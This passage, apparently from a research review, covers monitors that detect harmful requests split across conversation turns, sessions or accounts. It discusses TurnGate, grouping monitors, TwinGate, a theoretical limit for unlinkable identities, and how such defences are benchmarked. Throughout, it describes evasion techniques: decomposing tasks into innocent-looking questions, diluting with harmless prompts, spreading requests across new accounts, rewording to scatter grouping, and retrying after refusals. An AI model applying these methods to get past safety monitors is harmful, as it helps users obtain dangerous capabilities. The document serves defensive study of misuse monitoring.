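Here $h_{t-1}$ is the earlier conversation, $q_t$ is the latest question and $\tilde{r}_t$ is the model's draft answer, which the user hasn't seen yet. Suff equals 1 if these three together would enable a capable person to achieve the harmful goal *g*. The researchers call $t^*$ the closure turn.

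In the museum example, closure comes at turn four, so the monitor should step in after the chatbot has drafted the fourth answer but before the visitor sees it. If the monitor blocked at turn two, the chatbot would be refusing an ordinary question about oak furniture, because eight cabinets still fit the clue. Once the chatbot has delivered the fourth answer, the visitor knows where the prize is, and refusing a fifth question won't change that.

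The closure turn depends on the chatbot's answers as well as the visitor's questions. If the fourth draft said only that brass locks were common in the nineteenth century, three cabinets would still fit and the monitor could let the draft through. If the chatbot had volunteered the details of the locks at turn three, closure would have come then. A monitor that reads only the visitor's questions can't distinguish these cases.

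*THRD* (2026) describes a defence that checks answers only after the user has received them and uses the result at the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful answer is rarely enough to cause harm by itself. That holds for the museum's first three answers, but the defence would react to the fourth a turn too late.

Shen and colleagues give a monitor full credit for blocking at closure (turn $t^*$) and none for missing it. For a block at an earlier turn η, they calculate the credit in three ways, as zero, η/$t^*$ or (η/$t^*$)². Blocking the museum visitor at turn two would earn 0, 0.5 or 0.25.

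Closure is less clear-cut in practice because people start with different knowledge. A visitor who had already noticed which cabinets had brass locks would need only three answers. If the possible harm is severe, an operator may reasonably block before the information is complete and accept more needless refusals.

### Monitors that try to stop at the right turn

To train a monitor for this task, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with a labelled closure turn. They had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity through innocent-looking questions, changing its approach in response to the model's answers. After each answer, an automated evaluator judged whether the attacker had enough information, and the conversation ended once the attacker did. They also generated harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary. They produced 8,000 conversations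 of each kind from 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting prompts, and reserved separate prompts for testing.

TurnGate is a four-billion-parameter monitor model that reads the conversation and the draft answer at every turn. It first learns from labelled turns when to pass or block an answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for blocking at closure and penalises early blocks, misses and false alarms.

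The main comparison includes the Sequential Monitor, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues introduced in 2025. At each turn, it prompts a general-purpose language model, with no special training, to read all the user's questions so far and judge whether together they are harmful. Shen and colleagues also instructed GPT-5.2 to judge the whole conversation, including the draft answer.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
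|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2, conversation and draft answer | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Sequential Monitor with GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Model trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

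The Sequential Monitor caught far more harmful conversations than an ordinary guardrail, but it blocked more than a third of harmless ones. Its results depended heavily on the underlying model. With the small Qwen3 4B, it blocked only 10.2% of harmless conversations but missed 83.1% of harmful ones.

GPT-5.2 missed many more attacks when it could read the answers than when it saw only the questions. It also blocked fewer harmless conversations, so the instructions may have made it more lenient. Either way, showing a monitor the draft answer isn't enough. TurnGate's advantage may come mainly from training on individual turns, but these results don't separate the effect of that training from the benefit of seeing the answers.

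Reinforcement learning cut TurnGate's misses by 20.2 percentage points. Blocks before the attack was complete rose by 13.1 points, and blocks at closure rose by 7.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from early blocks, although Shen and colleagues attribute it to more accurate timing. Judging by the average timing error, the early blocks came about two turns too soon. The test can't measure lateness because every harmful conversation ends at closure, so a monitor that would have reacted at the next turn is counted as having missed the attack.

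TurnGate blocked about one harmless conversation in six. These conversations were designed to resemble the attacks, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But false alarms add up over turns as they do over chunks, so an operator should choose the threshold based on false alarms per conversation. This may not require elaborate statistics, since Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a simple alarm threshold, calibrated to control the risk of error, was competitive with more advanced sequential tests.

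Shen and colleagues also let the automated attacker interact with the defended system and change its approach each time it was blocked. After one round of five attempts, it had succeeded against TurnGate 26% of the time. After five rounds, its success rate was below 68%, compared with about 77% against Intention Analysis. TurnGate slows this attacker but doesn't reliably stop it if it persists.

TurnGate also did worse on subjects it hadn't been trained on. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity. When trained only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, up from 11.8% when trained on chemistry, and the share of harmless conversations it blocked rose from 2.6% to 26.1%.

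The choice of synthetic conversations can matter more than the choice of monitor. On Mishra and colleagues' paraphrased test, small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard ranked more than 99% of pairs correctly, although larger versions missed most of Shen and colleagues' attacks. The two tests use different measures, but their attacks also differ. Mishra and colleagues' template for a split request ends with the user asking the model to put the pieces together. That gives a guardrail something much more obvious to detect, and the museum visitor never makes such a request.

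### Conversations written by people

People attack models differently than automated systems do. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes MHJ, a collection of 537 attack conversations written by people, and argues that skilled attackers exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks don't. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), human testers working over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of single-message attacks below 10%.

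Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 attacks, including 35 conversations from MHJ and 35 from a public hacking event, but they report no separate result for these 70 human attacks. DeepContext missed about 36 of the 210, so its recall on the 70 could be anywhere from about 49% to 100%.

Automated systems generated all the attacks used to test TRACE and TurnGate. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a separate moderator that reads the conversation and warns the protected model about hidden intent. The moderator was trained on conversations that people had annotated, and it reportedly reduced attack success by 51.2%. Human labels may improve the training, but they don't show how the moderator handles attacks that people write.

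Mishra and colleagues tested whether training on synthetic conversations transfers to human ones. They trained CRA-Net on the paraphrased templates, then ran it on 750 three-turn attacks, which they describe as human-written, and 222 ordinary three-turn chats. The first version ranked 91.9% of pairs correctly and the second 92.9%, which they present as evidence that the training transfers.

The alarm threshold chosen on synthetic conversations didn't transfer. With it, the first version caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. Catching 90% would have meant flagging 16.2% of the ordinary chats. The second version was extremely sensitive to its threshold. In another test, it flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats at 0.476 and none at 0.492.

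Even the good ranking may have little to do with harm. The simple weighted score ranked only 6.3% of the same pairs correctly, so reversing its order would rank 93.7% correctly, more than either version of CRA-Net. The attacks and the ordinary chats came from different sources, and the ordinary chats probably wandered more between topics. A monitor could separate the two groups by that difference alone. A more convincing test would use harmful and harmless conversations that people wrote on the same subjects.

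Even a monitor that passed such a test could carry nothing over from one chat to the next, because each new chat normally starts a new transcript, state or score. If the museum visitor asked each question in a separate chat, a monitor limited to one conversation would process only one of them.

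## When the parts arrive in separate prompts

Suppose the museum visitor asks each of the four questions in a new chat, from a new account. The fourth chat contains only a question about which cabinets have brass locks, which a furniture restorer might ask in the same words. As with the toxicologist and the poisoner, no safeguard, however accurate, can tell the two apart from that prompt alone. It must either refuse the restorer or give the visitor the last clue.

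Real attackers have divided their work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first detection of suspicious activity in one such case to mid-September 2025. Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) names the attackers as GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, and says that AI performed up to 90% of the intrusion work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's findings. By its account, the attackers pursued thirty targets with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while separate software split the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from different sessions.

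That is good second-hand evidence that attackers divide tasks between sessions. It doesn't show that they used accounts Anthropic couldn't connect, and Anthropic did connect the sessions.

A model's own refusals offer limited protection against harmful requests split across separate prompts. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model divide each of 600 harmful aims into five innocent-looking questions, put them to other models, and combine the answers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to give answers more useful to the attacker. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but its answers were still among the more useful.

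### Remembering what one user has asked

The simplest way to link separate prompts is by account. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use a guardrail to score how suspicious each prompt is, and keep a list of each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts. A language model reads the list whenever the user sends a new prompt, and the service blocks the user if the list as a whole suggests misuse.

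Reading the list helped Llama 3 70B more than it helped a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on the same kind of attack. Llama 3 70B ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one 71% of the time when given single prompts and 86% of the time when given the lists. For Llama Guard 3, the figure rose from 76% to 79%.

Dilution is a problem here too. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that an attacker who added enough harmless prompts could still raise the false positive rate considerably. The saved prompts are useful only if the parts of a harmful request score as more suspicious than the user's ordinary prompts, and attackers split requests to prevent that. The method also depends on the user keeping the same account.

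### Grouping requests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then converts the request into a list of numbers, $e_t$, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. Instead of comparing the request with every earlier one, it finds the closest group:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j\, (e_t \cdot c_j)$$

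Here $c_j$ is the centre of group *j*. If the closest group is too far away, the request starts a new group. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from. When a new request is suspicious enough, or a group has collected several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the new request together with those the group has kept and decides whether to refuse the new one. Most requests skip this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

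For the test, one model directed several GPT-5.2 agents through hard cybersecurity exercises without telling any of them the overall aim. The directing model solved none of the exercises alone but solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. The researchers mixed these attacks into ordinary programming and web conversations and compared their monitor with one that scores each conversation separately.

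| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping clearly helps, but the results are weaker than they look. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, even if the attacker gets answers to all the others. In the harder test, the monitor refused about three harmless conversations for every two attack conversations in the traffic. Attacks are probably even rarer on most real services, which would make that ratio worse.

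Six testers with full access to the monitor also attacked it for two months. They found that describing related tasks in different vocabulary could scatter them across neighbouring groups, so the researchers changed the monitor to consider several nearby groups at once. The testers tried to fool the final language model with fake approvals, but failed in 82% of sessions. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers kept reusing variants of the same attack under new accounts, which the monitor could link. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise each task can still get past it.

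### Searching for a shared purpose

Ordinary embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so they can miss the link between parts of a plan that cover different subjects. Someone building a robot, for example, might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small embedding model, with 22 million parameters, to give similar embeddings to questions that serve the same purpose. They used pairs of questions from the same divided task and trained the model to place them closer together than questions from different tasks.

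When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the *K* most similar earlier questions and passes them all to a guardrail, which infers the likely task and labels it harmful or harmless. The table shows the share of harmful cases that two guardrails caught after another model reworded the questions. "Perfect retrieval" means that every retrieved question came from the same task.

| Guardrail | One earlier question | Five earlier questions | Five, perfect retrieval |
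|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

With five earlier questions, the trained retriever did almost as well as perfect retrieval, so most of the remaining errors came from the guardrails. About 91% of the cases they flagged were harmful. But in this test the retriever searched only among parts of divided tasks, and ordinary traffic contains much more that could cause errors.

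In a separate test, the researchers hid the questions among 50,000 real user messages. The top search result came from the same task 96% of the time. The figure fell to 77% when they added five similar-looking questions from other tasks for each search. With another 24 tasks mixed in as well, the five retrievers in the study found the right task first for 88% to 96% of harmless questions but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones. The researchers didn't run the guardrails on this traffic, so the false positive rate in a real service is unknown.

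TwinGate (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is meant for services that can't reliably tell who sent each request. It also learns to group the parts of harmful tasks, but it doesn't use a language model to judge them. If a request is almost identical to an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks any request whose purpose closely matches that of a stored request. Training pushes harmless requests away from these groups, so a close match is supposed to mean that both requests belong to the same harmful task.

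TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. When it blocked a task, the first block came on average between the second and third request. An automated attacker that succeeded 99% of the time without a defence succeeded 9% of the time against TwinGate. Its success rate was 18% when it knew the system's exact weights and adapted to them.

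Memory limits how many old requests a service can keep. One graphics card could hold about six million requests before it slowed down, which is 100 minutes of traffic at the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second. Sun, Li and colleagues merge similar old requests to save space, and detection still worked well when the database could hold only a quarter of the traffic. But a patient attacker could still wait until the service had deleted the earlier parts.

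### The same requests with different senders

All these systems use the requests themselves to infer which ones belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues, including two of TwinGate's designers, argued that this inference has a limit. They distinguish the requests that a service can connect to each other from the requests whose answers end up with the same person. A service can see the first grouping, but the second depends on what people do with the answers afterwards.

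Suppose four accounts ask the museum's four questions on the same day. They could all belong to one visitor who combines the answers, or to four strangers who are each curious about one detail. If the wording, timing and accounts are the same in both cases, any monitor will make the same decisions in both. Draft answers, probe scores and written statements of intent don't help tell the cases apart, because the service computes all of them from the same requests. They can show more precisely what each answer provides, but not who will combine it with others.

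So how much protection can a service get by blocking some of these requests anyway? Sun, Zhao and colleagues give the defender every advantage short of knowing who combines the answers. It has unlimited computing power, the full history of requests, and perfect knowledge of what each answer would provide. They then make these assumptions:

- The attacker requests each necessary part once and has no other way to get it.
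- Each part also has harmless requests from other users that ask for the same thing, and each of these matches only one part of one task.
- Nothing visible to the defender indicates which of the matching requests is the attacker's.
- The defender can decide at random whether to block, and knows which part of each task has the fewest matching harmless requests.

Under these assumptions, the lowest attack success rate that any defender can guarantee is

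$$\text{attack success} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

*B* is the average number of matching harmless requests that the defender blocks during one attack campaign. *D* is the number of harmless requests that the defender must block to stop every protected task. It is the sum, over all the tasks, of the number of harmless requests that match the part of each task with the fewest matches.

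Suppose the museum protects only one prize. While the visitor is collecting clues, other people ask 40 questions about upstairs cabinets, 30 about oak, 25 about clocks and 10 about brass locks. Blocking any one of the four parts stops the attack. Blocking the questions about locks affects the fewest questions from other people, so *D* is 10. If the chatbot blocks all of them, *B* is also 10 and the attack always fails. If it tosses a coin at the start and blocks them only on heads, *B* averages 5 and the attack succeeds half the time. Better classification can't improve this trade-off, since the chatbot already identifies exactly what information each person is requesting.

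Sun, Zhao and colleagues checked the result on 91 programming tasks with 365 necessary parts. When each part had one matching harmless request, stopping every attack meant blocking one part of each task, and so 91 of the 365 harmless requests (24.9%). With the 11,393 harmless requests they actually collected, the share blocked was 17.5%. These percentages apply only to harmless requests that match a necessary part, which may be a small share of a service's traffic.

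This result depends mostly on the assumption that nothing visible identifies the attacker. If the restorers all use long-standing accounts and the visitor uses a new one, the chatbot can trust the old accounts and block the first question about locks from any new account. In the arrangement of this kind most favourable to the defender, the defender stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of matching harmless requests. But across random, less favourable arrangements, a similar rule limited to blocking 1% of those requests let a median of 80% of attacks succeed.

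### What happens when the attacker tries again

The formula allows one attempt at each part, but a blocked attacker can simply open another account. If a service allows part *i* with probability $r_i$ on each independent attempt, and the attacker can try up to *R* times, the chance of getting every part is

$$V_R = \prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right]$$

Suppose an attack needs four parts and the service allows each request half the time. With one attempt at each part, the chance of getting all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With five attempts at each part, the chance of getting a given part is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the chance of getting all four is about 88%.

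Retries also undo the advantage of recognisable accounts. In the favourable arrangement, a defender limited to blocking 1% of matching harmless requests could stop every attack when the attacker had only one attempt. With two attempts, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with sixteen, 92% did.

An attacker can also learn from each refusal. In simulations, a standard trial-and-error algorithm that saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. The defender gains much less from the same decisions because it never finds out whether it blocked an attacker or an ordinary user.

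Retrying helps the attacker only if the service sometimes allows the part they need. If the service always blocked that part, retrying would achieve nothing, but ordinary users who needed it would never get it either. Sun, Zhao and colleagues show that if we count permanently refused users instead of individual refusals, the best possible trade-off is the same however many retries there are. Retries therefore defeat a service that refuses rarely and at random, but a service can still deny some users completely.

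The TwinGate results seem to conflict with this, since more attempts hardly improved the attacker's chances. TwinGate stored the failed attempts, which made later requests from the same attack easier to recognise. The formula for retries assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A monitor that stores past requests can violate that assumption, provided it can distinguish the attacker's retries from ordinary requests for the same thing.

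### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To compare existing designs with the theoretical limit, Sun, Zhao and colleagues needed tasks where splitting the request made a difference. The protected service refused all 91 of their tasks when asked outright, and the attacker's own model couldn't complete any of them alone. But the service answered the separate parts, and the combined answers passed an automatic test of the whole task.

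They compared ten policies, including one with no defence. A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matching harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table gives the results with one attempt at each part, first for task types similar to those used to train and tune the defences, and then for new types. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matching harmless requests blocked | Attack success, new tasks | Matching harmless requests blocked |
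|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a guardrail | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grouping across accounts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge with task descriptions | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Judge with a record of parts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
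| Matching to known parts | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact record of all parts supplied | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No policy stopped many attacks while staying within both limits. The last policy used information that no real service would have, because the researchers specified exactly which part each request supplied. It stopped every attack, but only by refusing more than a fifth of matching harmless requests.

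According to the abstract, attacks on new types of task succeeded at least 99% of the time after one attempt, but that is true only where matching harmless requests were most common, at about 11.5 for each attack request. With only one matching harmless request per attack request, the judge with a running summary held attack success to 40%, although it rose to 84% with five attempts. As the formula predicts, blocking a part that few people ask for means refusing fewer harmless requests.

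The comparison is probably too harsh on some existing designs. Four of the language-model judges read only the first 400 characters of a request, and in almost all the matching harmless requests the question came after that point, behind introductory text. The version of TwinGate tested also cut long requests short. These faults don't affect the formula or the policy with exact information, so the evidence for a limit is stronger than the evidence that any particular design is useless.

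TwinGate's results also depend heavily on which harmless requests are used to test it. In its designers' test, it blocked fewer than 0.2% of them, but these came from general collections and weren't chosen to match the harmful parts. In the later study, when TwinGate was set to stay within the limit for matching requests, it blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

### Identity, cost and control

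Nobody can tell from the requests alone who combines the answers, so Sun, Zhao and colleagues recommend looking for evidence elsewhere or limiting what people can do with the answers. The most direct remedy is to identify users reliably. If the service knows that one person owns all four accounts, it can judge the four questions together, much as a monitor does within a single conversation.

But identity checks make every user more identifiable in order to catch a few. People with good reasons to ask sensitive questions anonymously might stop asking, and those without accepted documents could lose access. Credentials that prove someone is a distinct person without revealing a name would make users less identifiable, but the service would still have to connect each person's requests. Liao and colleagues warn that storing and searching users' histories raises questions of consent, retention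 and access, and that unrelated questions might together look like a harmful task. If the service groups requests across accounts, it could refuse a user because of what strangers had asked. Identity checks at one company also can't reveal the parts of a task that an attacker requested from another.

Charging for new accounts requires less personal information. Suppose each account costs £5 and the attacker uses a new one for each attempt. In the earlier example, where the service allows each part half the time, an attacker who keeps trying needs two attempts per part on average, or eight accounts for all four parts. That costs £40, compared with £5 for an ordinary user. The extra cost might discourage a casual attacker, but a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002 could easily afford it, and some honest users could not afford even £5. Limiting how much a new account can do would have a similar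 effect without a fee, but legitimate new users would have to wait.

The third remedy is to control how people use the answers. This is most practical when the model acts through tools that the service runs. The service could restrict an agent to systems that the user has permission to test, or run the agent's code in an isolated environment and check what the assembled program does before releasing the program. Neither measure requires the service to know who sent the earlier requests. Plain text is much harder to control, because users can copy an answer and combine it with others wherever they like.

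## How these defences should be tested

A defence that tracks intent across a whole prompt should catch a harmful request however the attacker presents it, and should allow harmless prompts that look similar. Many published tests check only part of this, so a detector with a serious fault can still score very well on them.

### Tests that a poor detector can pass

The table shows how four crude, hypothetical detectors would handle four kinds of long prompt. The last kind contains scattered facts about a dangerous subject that are harmless even when combined, as in a safety officer's notes on the chemicals in a warehouse.

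| Detector | Diluted request | Split request | Ordinary harmless text | Harmless text with scattered sensitive facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything but overlooks short passages | Missed | Caught | Passed | Passed |
| Scores small pieces and takes the highest | Caught | Missed | Passed | Passed |
| Flags every long prompt | Caught | Caught | Flagged | Flagged |
| Flags any mention of a dangerous subject | Caught | Caught | Passed | Flagged |

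The first detector would get a perfect score on a test without diluted requests, and the second would get one on a test without split requests. The third would get a perfect score if all the harmless prompts were short, and the fourth if they were long but about innocuous subjects such as gardening.

Real detectors have similar faults. WildGuard missed diluted passages, chunking separates the parts of a split request, and Schwarz's probes flagged most harmless prompts on dangerous topics.

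Length is an especially easy cue to learn by accident. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that check an agent's record of tool calls for signs that it followed planted instructions. In one synthetic collection, the attacked runs tended to have shorter tool outputs. When the researchers lengthened those outputs, one detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. No detector trained on this collection did better than guessing on a second one, although one of the same designs ranked 99.6% of pairs correctly when trained on the second collection. A detector should therefore be tested on material from a source not used in its training.

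Padding a harmless question with encyclopaedia articles is not a fair control either, because She and colleagues found that such text makes guardrails more likely to label a prompt "safe". The false positive rate would therefore look too low. A better control would be the harmless requests that Fu and colleagues divided in the same way as their harmful ones.

Harmless tasks also show whether a model still works at all. In the December 2025 study of agents given up to 200,000 tokens of extra text, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero. Its score on harmful tasks collapsed too, which a tester with no harmless tasks could have mistaken for safety. In fact, it was refusing less often than before. (The results section says that the refusal rate halved, a smaller fall than the abstract reports.)

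### Harmful alone or harmful in context

In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, proposed a common test for two threats to agents: harmful tasks that a user splits into requests, and instructions planted in the output of a tool. They distinguish a message that is harmful by itself from one that is harmful only in context. For a message $m_t$, the conversation before it $\tau_{t-1}$ and a harmful goal *h*, a message is harmful in context if

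$$P(h \mid m_t) \approx 0 \quad \text{but} \quad P(h \mid \tau_{t-1}, m_t) \to 1$$

A monitor that reads the whole conversation could identify the user's goal with near certainty even when the message alone gives almost no evidence of it, as with the museum visitor's question about brass locks.

The benchmark has about 6,200 records of an agent working with a user and simulated tools. Each split task has three to thirteen requests, and a harder version inserts unrelated harmless requests between them. The benchmark also includes harmless tasks with several steps, and copies of the harmful records in which the agent refuses partway through.

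Each harmful record has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it acts on the overall goal. In one record, the agent drafts an email to trick employees out of their passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets full credit if its first alarm comes between messages 25 and 68, and none if it comes earlier or later. The window is more forgiving than Shen and colleagues' single closure turn, and perhaps too forgiving, because an alarm at message 67 earns full credit even though the agent has already collected and used the passwords.

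The table shows results for four monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model. The figures are percentages of harmful records, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | First alarm in window | Planted instructions caught | First alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
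| The intent of the whole conversation | 95.6 | 16.6 | No usable threshold | – |
| The agent's latest action, read in context | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

The monitor that judged the conversation's intent did best on split tasks by the usual measure but was useless against planted instructions. Every record used to test for planted instructions contains one, including the harmless records in which the agent ignores it, so the monitor detected harmful text in all of them. Judging what the agent did with the text worked against both threats.

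Nearly all the lost credit for timing came from early alarms, and many of these were reasonable. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email; two concerned steps that were already harmful; and one had no basis. The intent monitor also tended to flag a user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. Counting those alarms from the agent's next message would raise the monitor's timing score from 16.6% to 41.0%.

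The split tasks may be a weaker test of context than the definition suggests. A monitor that read one message at a time caught 78.4% of them, so most contain at least one step that looks harmful by itself. The model that wrote the agent's replies also had access to the overall goal and sometimes acted on it too soon. The harder records average 42 messages, compared with about 28 for the harmless records, so a monitor has more chances to raise an alarm on the harmful ones.

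In the refusal copies, the agent refused at the first harmful step, but the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the records for most of the underlying models. The intent monitor flagged 82% to 99%, often reacting to the refusal itself. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor that stops agents, but flagging the request could still be useful to a service that reviews users.

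A 10% limit on false alarms is also far too high for most services. With a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of main monitor and threat had no usable threshold on Gemma 4, because too many harmless records shared the highest scores. The thresholds in the table come from the same harmless records used to measure false alarms. Setting them in advance lowered the timing scores for split tasks by about 12 points on average.

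The labels are uncertain too. A language model chose the message at which each split task's window opens. A second model labelled 40 of the same records and chose the same message in only 27. Pramod and colleagues say that a good result on their benchmark can't be used to predict how a monitor would cope with a deliberate adversary.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence that trains the model on known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let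 through 71%.

In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defence they were given. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for automated search. The participants' result combines the attempts of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical attacker would succeed.

Most of the 12 defences deal with planted instructions, and none was built specifically for requests split across a prompt. The study's results therefore can't be used to predict how well an exchange classifier or a conversation monitor would hold up. They do show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence of robustness, because a defence trained on known attacks can do well on such a test by recognising them.

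Work from 2026 mostly supports this conclusion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that every family of defences it compares still has weaknesses under adaptive testing. It separates two tests that are easy to confuse. Attacks held back from training show whether a defence generalises to similar attacks, while renewed attacks on the finished defence show whether an attacker can find a new way around it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes similar failures in defences that read a model's internal states, which is a reason to test activation probes adaptively too. In one case it cites, researchers raised attack success to 100% by changing the attack from the defence's original evaluation in three ways.

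Some results are more encouraging. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that its guardrail stayed effective against several attacks that used the guardrail's feedback, one of which got past Prompt Guard 93% of the time. But the guardrail's designers ran that test themselves. The many hours that paid testers spent on Anthropic's exchange classifiers are better evidence that a defence can at least make attacks slow and laborious.

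Tests with adaptive attackers are still uncommon. Of the 11 evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only one included them. A useful report would state what the attacker knew, what feedback they received, and how often they succeeded after different numbers of attempts. TurnGate, for example, looked much weaker after five rounds of attempts than after one.

### When harmful prompts are rare

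Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million exchanges are harmful. A detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% catches 90 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, so only 90 of its roughly 5,090 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

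To make half the flags correct in this example, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.0009%. Raising recall to 100% would add only ten correct flags.

This problem usually doesn't show up in tests because they contain so many attacks. In Abbasi and colleagues' audit, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving agents, reports that 60% of its best monitor's alerts are correct when 8.1% of runs are bad, a rate it calls realistic. If only one run in 100,000 were bad, about one alert in 5,900 would be correct, assuming the same recall (95.4%) and false positive rate (5.6%).

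The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the kind of harmless material in the test. At an attack rate of 2%, 7.6% of the alerts from one of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors were correct. The figure was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were deliberately hard cases. Testers should report results for ordinary and hard cases separately, because the right mixture of the two depends on the service.

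Whether 1.8% precision is good enough depends on what the operator does with flagged exchanges. If the software only refuses to answer them, it interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000. That may be acceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic, especially if users can get an answer from a less capable model. Closing accounts on the same evidence would be indefensible, since more than 98% of the flagged exchanges are harmless.

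Sending flagged exchanges to a second detector can help a lot. If the second detector also has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives, 81 harmful and 50 harmless ones remain, and 62% of the final flags are correct. But harmless exchanges that the first detector wrongly flagged will often be difficult for the second to classify too. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, only about 14% of the final flags are correct.

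Reviewers have limited time. At five minutes each, 5,090 flags would take them about 424 hours, while the 131 flags left after the better second stage would take about 11. Without a second stage, reviewers would also be reading thousands of innocent people's conversations.

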